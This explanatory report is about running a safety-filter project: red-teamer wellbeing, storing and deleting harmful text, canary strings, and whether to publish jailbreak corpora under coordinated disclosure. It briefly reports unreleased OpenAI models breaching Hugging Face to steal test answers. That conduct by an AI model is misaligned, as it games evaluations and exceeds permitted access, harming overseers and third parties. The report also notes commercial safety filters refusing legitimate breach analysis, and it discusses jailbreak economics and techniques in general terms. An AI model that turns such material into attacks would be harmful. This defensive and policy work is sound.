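Red-teamers have to think like the people they imitate, and limiting how much they read doesn't help them stop. Pendse and colleagues look to other professions for ways to help. Some actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something that reminds them who they are apart from the character. They also debrief by talking with others about how it felt to play the part.

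A red-teamer could adapt this by thinking of the malicious user as a separate person who works alongside them. Pendse and colleagues also suggest using a different username, computer profile and chat application for attacks, and switching out of them when the session ends. In team meetings, people would discuss how a successful attack felt as well as how they did it. This might help someone who worries that a talent for writing racist abuse reveals something about their character.

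Some journalists who handle war footage imagine putting on a raincoat before they start, or picture bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. Journalists also write down how stress usually shows in their behaviour, emotions, beliefs and body, so that they can recognise the signs and cut back. Advice from social work is to vary people's cases. For example, a red-teamer who has spent a week posing as an abuser could spend the next one checking whether the filter wrongly blocks harmless messages.

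These ideas are based on custom in the other professions, and nobody appears to have tested them on red-teamers. A red-teamer has to invent the abuse, while an actor performs lines someone else wrote, so a routine that works in the theatre may be too weak for red-teaming. But the routines take only a few minutes of paid time a day. The separate computer profile would be worth having anyway, because it keeps attack prompts out of people's ordinary accounts.

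### Counselling, colleagues and confidentiality

Companies mention counselling more often than any other support, but the evidence for it is weak. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which moderators who talked to their colleagues were less distressed, as were those who had mental health services available, but using the services was not linked to lower distress. This doesn't show that counselling fails, because people who feel worse are more likely to seek it.

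In other studies, some moderators avoided counselling because they were afraid that the counsellor would report them to their employer. Others didn't want to traumatise the counsellor by describing what they had seen, or preferred to leave work at work. A project can address most of these concerns by choosing a counsellor who is independent of the employer and experienced with such material, promising confidentiality in writing, and paying people for time spent in sessions. People who don't want to talk could do written exercises instead.

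Kirk and colleagues concede that counselling may be too expensive for an ordinary university lab, so it may have to rely on campus services or free public resources. Regular conversation with colleagues is cheaper. If ten annotators met for half an hour each week, five weeks of meetings would take 25 paid hours, or 5% of the 500-hour budget. Pendse and colleagues also propose paying current and former content moderators to act as peer supporters for red-teamers, since they know what handling such material is like.

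Some people won't speak up in a meeting, so Kirk and colleagues recommend offering both anonymous and individual ways to give feedback. The partners need to make sure that these options also reach people who leave. One designer in Qian and colleagues' interviews noticed that a platform showed its feedback form only to workers who completed the task, so it missed anyone who had quit because the work was too upsetting. Another designer adapted a survey tool to appear when people tried to exit. The form should be optional, as someone who has just stopped work in distress may not want to fill it in.

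Confidentiality agreements can undermine support for red-teamers. Red-teamers often sign one that forbids them to reveal the weaknesses they find, which is reasonable when a working attack could help a criminal. Pendse and colleagues observe that such agreements may not cover a person's feelings about the work, which would leave red-teamers from different companies free to support one another. But a worker who isn't sure what the agreement covers will probably say nothing to anyone. The contract should therefore state that workers may tell family, doctors, counsellors, lawyers and unions what kind of work they do and how it affects them, and that only attack prompts, hazardous details and other people's personal data are secret.

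### When another company employs the annotators

Workers can easily lose these protections when a company hires a contractor, as happened in OpenAI's project in Kenya. OpenAI had left pay and mental health support to its contractor, Sama.

Crowdwork platforms are another party that can pass responsibility to someone else. In Qian and colleagues' design sessions, a platform employee thought that platforms hosting such tasks should give workers someone to contact, and recalled one red-teaming project for which the platform had provided mental health professionals. A crowdworker scorned task designers who only list another organisation's phone number, and argued that whoever sets the task should provide the help.

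The worker's principle is a good one because the partners decide what people read. If they use a contractor, the contract should guarantee the workers a minimum wage and not just set a price per label, ban quotas for distressing text, let workers skip text freely, and provide counselling that the partners fund directly. The partners also need to check that the contractor complies. An anonymous survey sent straight to the annotators and a right to inspect pay records would have revealed much of the disagreement over the Kenyan project while the work was under way.

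Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies and universities, has published voluntary guidelines for companies that buy data labelling, which the partners can use as a starting point. Under the guidelines, buyers should pay workers above the local living wage, run a pilot before the main project, test their instructions and give workers a regular way to communicate with them. In June 2025 members of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, decided to draw up a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation on platform work. The convention would bind only the countries that ratify it, so the partners can't assume it will protect annotators in the country the contractor chooses.

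### After the last batch

Kirk and colleagues recommend a debriefing at the end of the job, in which the coordinators explain what the research is likely to achieve and everyone can speak openly about what went wrong. Pendse and colleagues also suggest telling red-teamers which safety features resulted from their attacks. Moderators felt better about their work when they knew it had helped someone, but they seldom found out. A one-hour meeting for ten people costs ten hours' pay, and it lets the partners learn which messages people found hardest before starting another project.

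Annotators may need help after that meeting, and many contractors have no health insurance through their work. Pendse and colleagues mention a contract moderator without adequate insurance who asked full-time colleagues to help pay for a psychiatrist's appointment. If the partners offered ten annotators six counselling sessions each, to be used within a year of the last batch, this would cost at most $9,000 at $150 a session. It would cost $2,700 if three annotators used every session and the others used none. The partners should set the money aside at the start, because a research grant may have closed by the time someone asks for help.

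Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could eventually get lasting cover through a professional association like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Its members qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working a little over 100 days. An annotator who spends 25 days on the partners' messages would fall far short of either threshold without other similar work, and would still depend on whatever cover the partners' contract provided.

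## Storing harmful text and deleting it

By the end of labelling, the 30,000 messages may be in a dozen places, including the labelling tool, engineers' laptops, a contractor's server and last week's backups. Someone can steal any of these copies, and people on the project can share one by mistake, often through a link that works for anyone who has it. Colleagues can also come across the text without warning, for example when they restore a backup or when their AI assistant searches the company's shared drives. If a copy reaches the open web, an AI developer's crawler (a program that collects web pages) can add it to the training data of a later model.

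### What data companies have exposed

In June 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, kept project files for clients such as Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could read the files and, in some cases, edit them. Reporters found thousands of pages, including confidential instructions, contractors' private email addresses and notes on their performance. Scale turned off public sharing and said it would investigate. The reported files were instructions and staff records, not collections of harmful text. But instructions for a filter project usually include examples of what to label, so a contractor that shared them the same way could publish some of the partners' worst messages.

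Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and others, lost data to hackers in March 2026 through malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used free tool. According to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. There were also unconfirmed reports that the hackers had customers' datasets.

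In June, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customers was also very limited, because many of them have the experts work on the customer's own platform. The company gave no figures and has an obvious interest in playing down the breach. It also said all the leading AI labs had since increased their work with it, although Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta had stopped using it. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions and lists biometrics and computer screenshots among the exposed information. Mercor denies the plaintiffs' allegations. None of these accounts mentions harmful text.

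If the partners use a contractor, its annotators should work in the partners' own labelling tool so that the contractor never holds a copy. The contract should also ban software that takes screenshots of annotators' work, because it copies whatever the annotator is reading to a server that nobody has secured for harmful text.

Companies that specialise in hosting datasets can be breached too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion that reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer's data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its unreleased models were responsible. According to Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against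 Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the models were trying to steal the answers to a test. A test set may therefore need protection even if it has little value to a human thief.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Partners trying to work out which suicide messages or weapons requests had leaked could easily face the same refusals. They should choose a model in advance that lets them analyse the data without sending it to another company.

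### Biosecurity data levels

The closest thing to a ready-made storage scheme is one for pathogen data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts this data into five levels according to the dangerous abilities an AI model could learn from it. Most biological data is at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on virus variants that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural ones. Level 1 requires access logs and download limits, level 2 adds hardware keys, level 3 adds approval of each use, and level 4 adds advance screening.

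Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks about human viruses. It improved when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it further on human viruses, so withholding data protects only as long as other people can't get the data.

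Several of these ideas would work for text. At the higher levels, researchers would use a "trusted research environment", in which they send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. An engineer could train the partners' filter this way without opening any weapons messages. Software can also flag suspicious behaviour without reading the files, such as a large download the week before someone leaves their job. The partners could also plant a decoy, such as a folder with an enticing name and harmless contents, that alerts them when anyone opens it.

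Other parts of the scheme suit biological data better than text. Download limits make sense for huge collections of sequences, but 3,500 messages of 500 characters take up less than two megabytes, and one correct set of instructions may be all a thief needs. Bloomfield and colleagues also prefer to store numerical summaries instead of raw data where possible. The usual numerical summary of a text is an embedding, but in 2023 John Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of short texts word for word from their embeddings. The scheme's higher levels also use facial recognition and records of how people type, which would give the partners more sensitive data to protect.

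The biggest difference is that the biology scheme ranks data by only one danger. A message from someone pleading for help would be level 0, even though it is distressing and extremely private. The partners need to set rules for each kind of text.

| Text | Who may read it | Where it sits | What the log records | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses written for the project | Anyone on the project | Shared project drive | Changes | When the filter retires |
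| Hate speech and invented self-harm messages | Named researchers; annotators who agreed to the topic | Restricted folder; labelling tool with downloads turned off | Each batch opened or exported | Training copies after two years; test set when the filter retires |
| Real users' messages, even harmless ones | As above, after software has masked personal details | As above, with the list of sources in a separate place | As above, plus deletion requests | When the agreed period ends, or sooner if the writer withdraws |
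| Weapons requests without working details; attack prompts that still work | Weapons specialists and two named engineers | Encrypted server that requires a hardware key | Every opening, with name and time | One year after the last test |
| Complete weapons replies | Weapons specialists | Encrypted computer with no network connection | Every opening, signed by a second person | Within 30 days of the test |

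The table has no row for unlawful text because the partners must not store it. The storage periods are judgements, since nobody has measured how the risk of a leak grows with time. Someone outside the engineering team should read the logs every week, because unread logs are useful only after a leak.

To protect colleagues who find a folder by accident, the partners should put a short note at the top that describes the contents and names a person to call. The folder's name should be dull, because a label such as "weapons instructions" would warn a technician but also help a thief find the material.

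### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker that lets AI developers recognise a file and leave it out of their training data. To make one, a project generates a long random code, checks that a web search doesn't find it, and puts it in every file. If a trained model can reproduce the code, its training data included at least one text containing it.

Researchers introduced these strings to protect tests. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) cites an example in which GPT-4 solved all ten coding problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the old answers. A leaked test set for a safety filter could become useless in the same way, because most new filters start from a language model trained on much of the web. A later model trained on weapons instructions could also learn to give them.

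The best-known string belongs to BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models published in 2022. Many later benchmarks included the BIG-bench string in their own, so a developer who filters out text containing it would exclude the newer tests too. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its published results for GPT-4 after finding that parts of it had accidentally ended up in the training data.

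Models have learned the canary string anyway. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the base version of GPT-4 could reproduce it, and that GPT-4 also recalled large pieces of code from several of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a later blog post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the string too. Reproducing the string is weak evidence that a model has seen the tests, because the string also appears in blog posts and other benchmarks, but recalling the tasks' code is much stronger evidence.

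*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a canary string works only if developers look for it and choose to act on it. Google chooses not to filter by canary strings and looks for benchmark material in other ways. These methods can detect a copied question that has lost its string, but only if Google knows the benchmark, so they wouldn't detect the partners' unpublished messages.

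*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, shows how a project can check for its string. The string has 28 characters. Its developers published it in the benchmark's public files and attached it to every item in a private set. They search a model's output for an exact match, ignoring capital letters and extra spaces. Then they look for near matches by comparing the string *t* with each stretch of output *w* of the same length:

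similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn *w* into *t*) ÷ (length of the longer one)

The design has two weaknesses. First, only the last six characters look random, and the rest is the benchmark's name and the word "canary". A model that guessed the readable part and got the whole ending wrong would still score about 0.79 (1 − 6/28), so the threshold for a match has to be well above that. Second, the benchmark's developers used the same string for the public and private files. They reason that if a model recites the string and its makers never had access to the public files, the private set must have leaked. But it is very hard to show that a model's makers never crawled a public page. The partners should use a longer random code, and a different one for each place or person that receives a copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source.

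A canary string is easily lost when text is copied. Someone who pastes one message into a forum will probably leave out the odd-looking code, even if the project attached it to every message. Paraphrasing or translating the message also removes it. Software that prepares training data can also split a long file into pieces, so that only one piece contains the string.

If the partners attached the string only to harmful messages and forgot to remove it before training, their filter would learn that the string means "harmful" and might learn little else. Anyone could also use a published string to search for stray copies of the data. This risk is acceptable for hate speech, but for the weapons messages the partners should keep the strings secret and use them to search their own drives and email.

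Developers often use a classifier to pick high-quality web pages for training, which can make a model more likely to learn a leaked test set. In experiments for *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, the classifiers that helped models learn most efficiently also tended to rank benchmark questions highly. With one of them, a developer who kept only the top 5% of pages would be about 20 times as likely to train on a leaked question. A tidy list of harmful test questions and answers might also rank highly, though a post full of slurs probably wouldn't.

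### Encrypted archives and crawlers

In 2023 Alon Jacovi and colleagues urged researchers to encrypt test data instead of uploading it as plain text. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, comes in a password-protected archive with the password published beside it. Ordinary crawlers don't enter passwords, so this keeps the questions out of most training data, at least until someone posts the contents, but anyone who wants the questions can still open the archive. For stored weapons messages, the partners need a secret password or key, and they shouldn't keep it in the same account as the archive.

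An ordinary encrypted ZIP file still shows the names of the files inside, so those names should not reveal what the files contain. Encryption also doesn't protect text while someone is reading it. An annotator who opens the archive and saves a copy on the desktop has created an unprotected file.

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay out of certain folders by listing them in a public file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary and the list reveals that the folders exist. The owner can also block known crawlers, but this doesn't stop those that pretend to be ordinary visitors. A login page gives better protection than either method. The partners have no reason to put their working copy on a public website.

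### Deleting the text without losing the results

Nobody can steal or leak text that the partners have deleted. Text they keep becomes riskier as staff leave and new people inherit folders they don't understand. European data protection law lets researchers keep personal data longer than most other users can, but only while they need it for research.

There are also good reasons to keep the data. Other researchers may want to check the results. The partners will want to retrain the filter when a better language model appears, and if the filter starts blocking harmless messages, they may need the training data to find out why. Some funders insist on long retention. The EPSRC, a British government funder of engineering and physical sciences, expects researchers to keep data for at least ten years, so the partners should agree on any earlier deletion before they accept a grant.

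They can delete the text and still keep something useful.

| What the partners keep | What they can still do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of each message | Check that another copy is identical | Read the message |
| Labels and the filter's scores | Recalculate error rates and annotators' agreement | Find out why the filter made a mistake |
| The generation recipe: rules, prompts, model and settings | Make a similar dataset | Reproduce the original exactly |
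| The trained filter | Test it on new messages | Retrain it on the old ones |

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a text, and it can't identify a paraphrase. Someone who suspects that a dataset contains a particular message can check by hashing the message and comparing the result with the dataset's hashes. This matters for short messages from real people. Including a key in the calculation prevents this check, as long as the key stays secret.

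For most synthetic messages, keeping the recipe is an excellent substitute for keeping the text, although a company may withdraw the model that wrote it. For complete weapons replies, the partners should keep only the scores and the labelling rules, not the recipe, because anyone with the recipe and a capable helpful-only model could make more of them. If another team later doubts the result, authorised specialists can test the stored filter on fresh replies. Unlike repeating the old test, this would show whether the filter works on new text.

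The 3,000-message test set is worth keeping longer than the training data, because the partners can compare next year's filter with this year's only by testing both on the same messages. It is also a tenth of the size, so there is less harmful text to guard.

Deleting text usually leaves copies in backups. If the partners encrypted each kind of text with its own key from the beginning, they can destroy the key to make every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. They still have to find the unencrypted copies. A list of recipients and a search for the canary strings will help, and any contractor should confirm its own deletions in writing. Model providers may also keep what customers send them for a while, so the partners should check the providers' terms before generating anything. To test whether the deletion is complete, someone should try to recover and read a deleted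 message from last month's backup.

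## Whether publishing attack corpora does more harm than good

The partners can delete their own copies of a message, but not the copies that strangers download after publication. This matters most for the attack prompts their red-teamers collect while testing filters and chatbots. Other teams could use these prompts to test their own filters, but someone else could use them to get forbidden answers from a commercial model. Developers use the word "jailbreak" for an attack prompt or technique that works.

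### The argument against publication

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Attack prompts fit this definition, but so do chemistry textbooks, and Bostrom thinks the best response is often to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist. The case against publishing an attack corpus therefore has to show more than that someone could misuse it. It needs three premises:

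1. The corpus gives attackers something they lacked.
2. Attackers will use it before defenders fix the weakness.
3. Defenders could get the benefit without full publication.

If either of the first two is false, publishing does little damage. If only the third is false, publishing does some damage but also some good that nobody could get another way, so the partners would have to weigh the damage against the good. The answers can differ between prompts in the same file.

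### What attackers already have

Bostrom points out that specific data, general ideas and merely drawing attention to something public can all be hazardous. One corpus can pose all three hazards. A stored reply with working weapons instructions is hazardous data. A new technique is a hazardous idea, because someone who understands it can write prompts that the corpus doesn't contain. A list of old prompts from public forums can still help an attacker if it records which ones work best. The partners could leave the success rates out of such a list, since other researchers can measure them again.

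Attackers didn't need researchers to publish the first jailbreaks. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from forums, chat groups and websites, covering the year to December 2023. Five of the most effective worked about 95% of the time on OpenAI's models at the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The repeated attack prompts in WildChat are good evidence that people reuse public prompts, but not that they do serious harm with them, since most of the flagged messages in WildChat were sexual.

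In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an article for the website AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks to design explosives and plan attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say where the group got its techniques. The case suggests that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that they got them from published research.

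How much a published corpus helps an attacker depends on the attacker's skill. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Top experts are above this zone. In April 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the American think tank CNAS. Few criminals have that much skill, but they may not need it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using simple techniques that were already public.

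How an attack is published also affects who benefits. A prompt that works when pasted unchanged helps people with almost no skill, while a general description of the weakness mostly helps people who could almost have found it themselves.

### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the danger that a publication adds beyond what people could already find or do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it. The steps are meant for open-weight models, but the partners can adapt them to attack prompts. The answers below are a first attempt at this.

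| Step | Prompts that produce hate speech | Prompts that produce weapons instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Trolls who want a lot of abuse quickly | Someone with a little training who lacks some steps |
| Existing risk | People write abuse themselves, and open models write it on request | Textbooks and weaker models give general information but less reliable detail |
| Existing defences | Websites moderate posts, whoever wrote them | Providers filter replies and close accounts; governments control some materials |
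| Evidence of added risk | Probably small | Depends on whether the prompt works on a model better than the freely available ones |
| Ease of new defences | Websites can adjust their moderation | Providers can block the prompt, but nobody can take back an answer |
| Uncertainty | Whether cheap abuse would overwhelm moderators | Whether the answers are correct; whether variants of the prompt still work |

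When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven studies of misuse, only one covered every step. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. Claims that a corpus adds no risk, or a great deal, are therefore usually guesses.

The US government and Anthropic had to make such a comparison in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, and the government imposed export controls three days after the model's launch. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model the company tested could write the one demonstration of an attack. On that evidence, the technique gave attackers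 almost nothing new. Anthropic had the most to gain from this comparison, but the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had also retrained its filter.

The test's result depends on the baseline, which is a serious weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists companies comparing a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. If each release may be 5% riskier than the one before, every release can pass while the total risk doubles after 15 releases (1.05^15 ≈ 2.1). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends first deciding how much total risk is tolerable. For attack corpora, the partners should ask what their prompts and everything already public would together let an attacker do, not only what the prompts add to last year's collection.

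Researchers also often justify publishing by arguing that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think this argument shouldn't count, because every team can use it to excuse itself. They suggest asking which decision you would want the whole field to make.

### Whether a fix arrives first

Computer-security researchers have a standard answer to the second premise. Someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this usually works because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. The waiting period is getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's standard wait from 90 days to 30 for serious software flaws and 45 for others, because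 AI tools find flaws faster.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI research can rely on the software security practice of disclosing flaws so that they can be fixed. Their examples are mostly of people using AI against society, such as criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. That fraud exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Attack prompts are closer to the software case because they exploit a product. If the product runs on a company's servers, the company can change it for every user at once.

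But retraining a filter rarely fixes a weakness as completely as a software patch does, because a filter that has learned to block one prompt may still miss a variant with the same purpose. Anthropic's retrained filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic says the replies that still get through lack enough detail to help an attacker. If a technique exposed something worse, a 1% failure rate would still mean up to 100 successes in 10,000 attempts.

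Google has said that such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a crude block can be quick to build but removing its false alarms can take much longer.

The partners can test whether a fix covers variants. If they have 40 prompts that exploit one weakness, they could give the developer 20 and withhold the other 20. If the repaired system blocks the first group but not the second, the developer has only taught it to recognise particular prompts, and publishing the rest would still help attackers. The partners should then hand over the remaining prompts and write new ones for the next test.

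For open-weight models, waiting to publish may achieve nothing. A developer can stop distributing a model, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that it can't revoke the copies people already have. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only real remedy was to replace locks all over the world.

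However, open-weight models weaken the first premise as well as strengthening the second. An attacker who can download a version with its refusals removed has little use for a prompt that gets past the original's safeguards. The prompt is more dangerous to a business that runs an open model on its website, because visitors can't alter the model. Such businesses may be slow to update, and the partners won't know about all of them.

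A developer can stop its model from repeating a complete reply to a request for weapons instructions, but the published copy stays useful. People can also use harmful examples to weaken a model's safeguards, and blocking individual prompts doesn't prevent this.

### What defenders can learn in private

A model's developer seldom needs attacks on it to be published, because testers can report them privately. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two such collaborations with OpenAI. In one, an American government institute found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Its testers had access to helpful-only versions and other tools that the public never sees, which let them find more than they could have from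 outside. OpenAI used the findings to retrain its classifiers, among other fixes.

Other defenders are worse off. A university group can't get OpenAI's red-teaming prompts just by asking, and it may not have the money to make its own collection. After Anthropic published its crowdworkers' attacks, Meta took the training prompts for its first Llama Guard filter from that collection and wrote new replies to them. Meta didn't show how the filter would have performed without the data, but there were few alternatives at the time.

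Vidgen and colleagues provide better evidence that attack data improves filters. Their hate-speech filter became much more accurate as they trained it on messages written to fool it. The messages are public, so any team can train on them. But they are distressing rather than hazardous, so we can infer little from this result about the value of publishing attacks on weapons safeguards.

Public corpora also let people compare filters on the same prompts. If each company tests its filter on a private collection, readers can't tell whether a 99% score reflects a good filter or easy prompts. The comparison gets less useful as developers train on the public prompts, so a corpus also needs prompts they haven't seen, which is a reason to keep part of it private.

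### Checking what companies say

The strongest argument for openness is probably that outsiders need to check companies' claims. Companies want to announce that their safeguards worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the jailbreaks reported to them, often by rules nobody else can see. Bostrom, who takes the dangers of information seriously, also warns that secrecy has often served special interests.

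*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that Gleave runs, is an example of an outside check. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but breaking those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. This gap is hard to discover from the companies' own reports. But passing one test doesn't make a model secure. Within a week, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

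Testers can run a test like this without publishing their prompts. They can publish the results and the procedure, and let a second independent group inspect the prompts. Readers then have to trust those two groups, which is not as good as checking for themselves but much better than trusting the company alone.

The third premise is therefore mostly true for working attacks on weapons safeguards, provided that independent researchers can get access to them. Without that access, withholding the prompts protects companies from scrutiny as well as the public from attackers. The premise is much weaker for old prompts and for hate speech, because restricting access takes work and would keep out small teams for little gain in safety. Old prompts are particularly suitable for publication, since those that no longer work on any important model can still be used to train a filter to recognize attacks.

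### Researchers with nowhere to report

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a weakness to the affected developer and allowing time for a fix before publishing. It depends on the developer having a way to receive reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Even companies that discussed AI flaws rarely accepted reports of jailbreaks.

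In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks, and both run reward programmes for weapons-related ones. But researchers must apply to join and sign a confidentiality agreement that can prevent them from ever discussing what they found. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

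The agreements may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is better because anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, though it doesn't pay.

The partners should read these terms before submitting anything, because joining the wrong programme could prevent them from publishing their own test results. The university needs to publish, and the company may want to warn its customers.

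Even a researcher who finds the right form may have to fill in several. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and only one gave guidance on CSAM, so a tester could break the law by attaching the evidence. They built a free tool that creates one standard report and can send it to several developers and coordinating bodies, though a company can still ignore it.

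### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports year-round, publish their rules for grading severity, narrow their confidentiality agreements and share jailbreak data with one another. Later, an independent clearinghouse would take in reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once. After a limited period for fixes, researchers could publicly describe their work and receive credit. The clearinghouse could also hold shared datasets for training filters, which would give defenders much of the benefit of a public corpus. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988.

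Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so it might gain work or influence from such a system, but the complaints are specific enough for companies to answer. Even these critics of secrecy would let confidentiality agreements cover full prompts and harmful outputs. They want researchers to be free to describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or a set period. This would inform the public about weaknesses without publishing a corpus of attacks.

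Only some weaknesses call for advance notice to developers. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent testing organisation, reserves it for serious security vulnerabilities with a feasible fix. These include universal jailbreaks, but Transluce puts most flaws in model behaviour in a separate category. The partners could do the same. If they find that a chatbot is slightly too willing to repeat a stereotype, they can publish without waiting for the developer, but if they find a working way to get weapons instructions, they should tell every affected developer first.

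There is no agreed period that researchers should wait before publishing. The 30 to 45 days in Anthropic's software policy would be a reasonable starting point for a hosted model, since the company retrained Fable 5's filter within about two and a half weeks under heavy pressure. If the fix fails on the prompts the partners kept back, they should extend the period, but only for a fixed time and with a published reason. Otherwise a slow developer could keep the finding secret indefinitely. When the period ends, the partners can publish the fact that the safeguard failed without publishing the prompts.

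### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Developers need to know which of thousands of possible jailbreaks to fix first. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four criteria. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
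| Breadth | Works for one narrow task | Works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes a lot of skill and effort to use | Works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Anthropic's example is the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have been serious, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner can find the flaw.

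Developers can't yet learn much from the levels about what to do. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It has set no response or deadline for the lower levels, so a researcher who reports a CJS-2 jailbreak can't tell from the scale when a fix is due.

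The scale also measures how urgently a developer should fix a jailbreak, while the partners need to know how much danger publishing it would add. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, even though republishing it adds little danger. The partners can adapt the scale by grading each jailbreak twice, once as things stand and once as if they had published it. The difference between the two scores is a rough measure of the danger publication would add.

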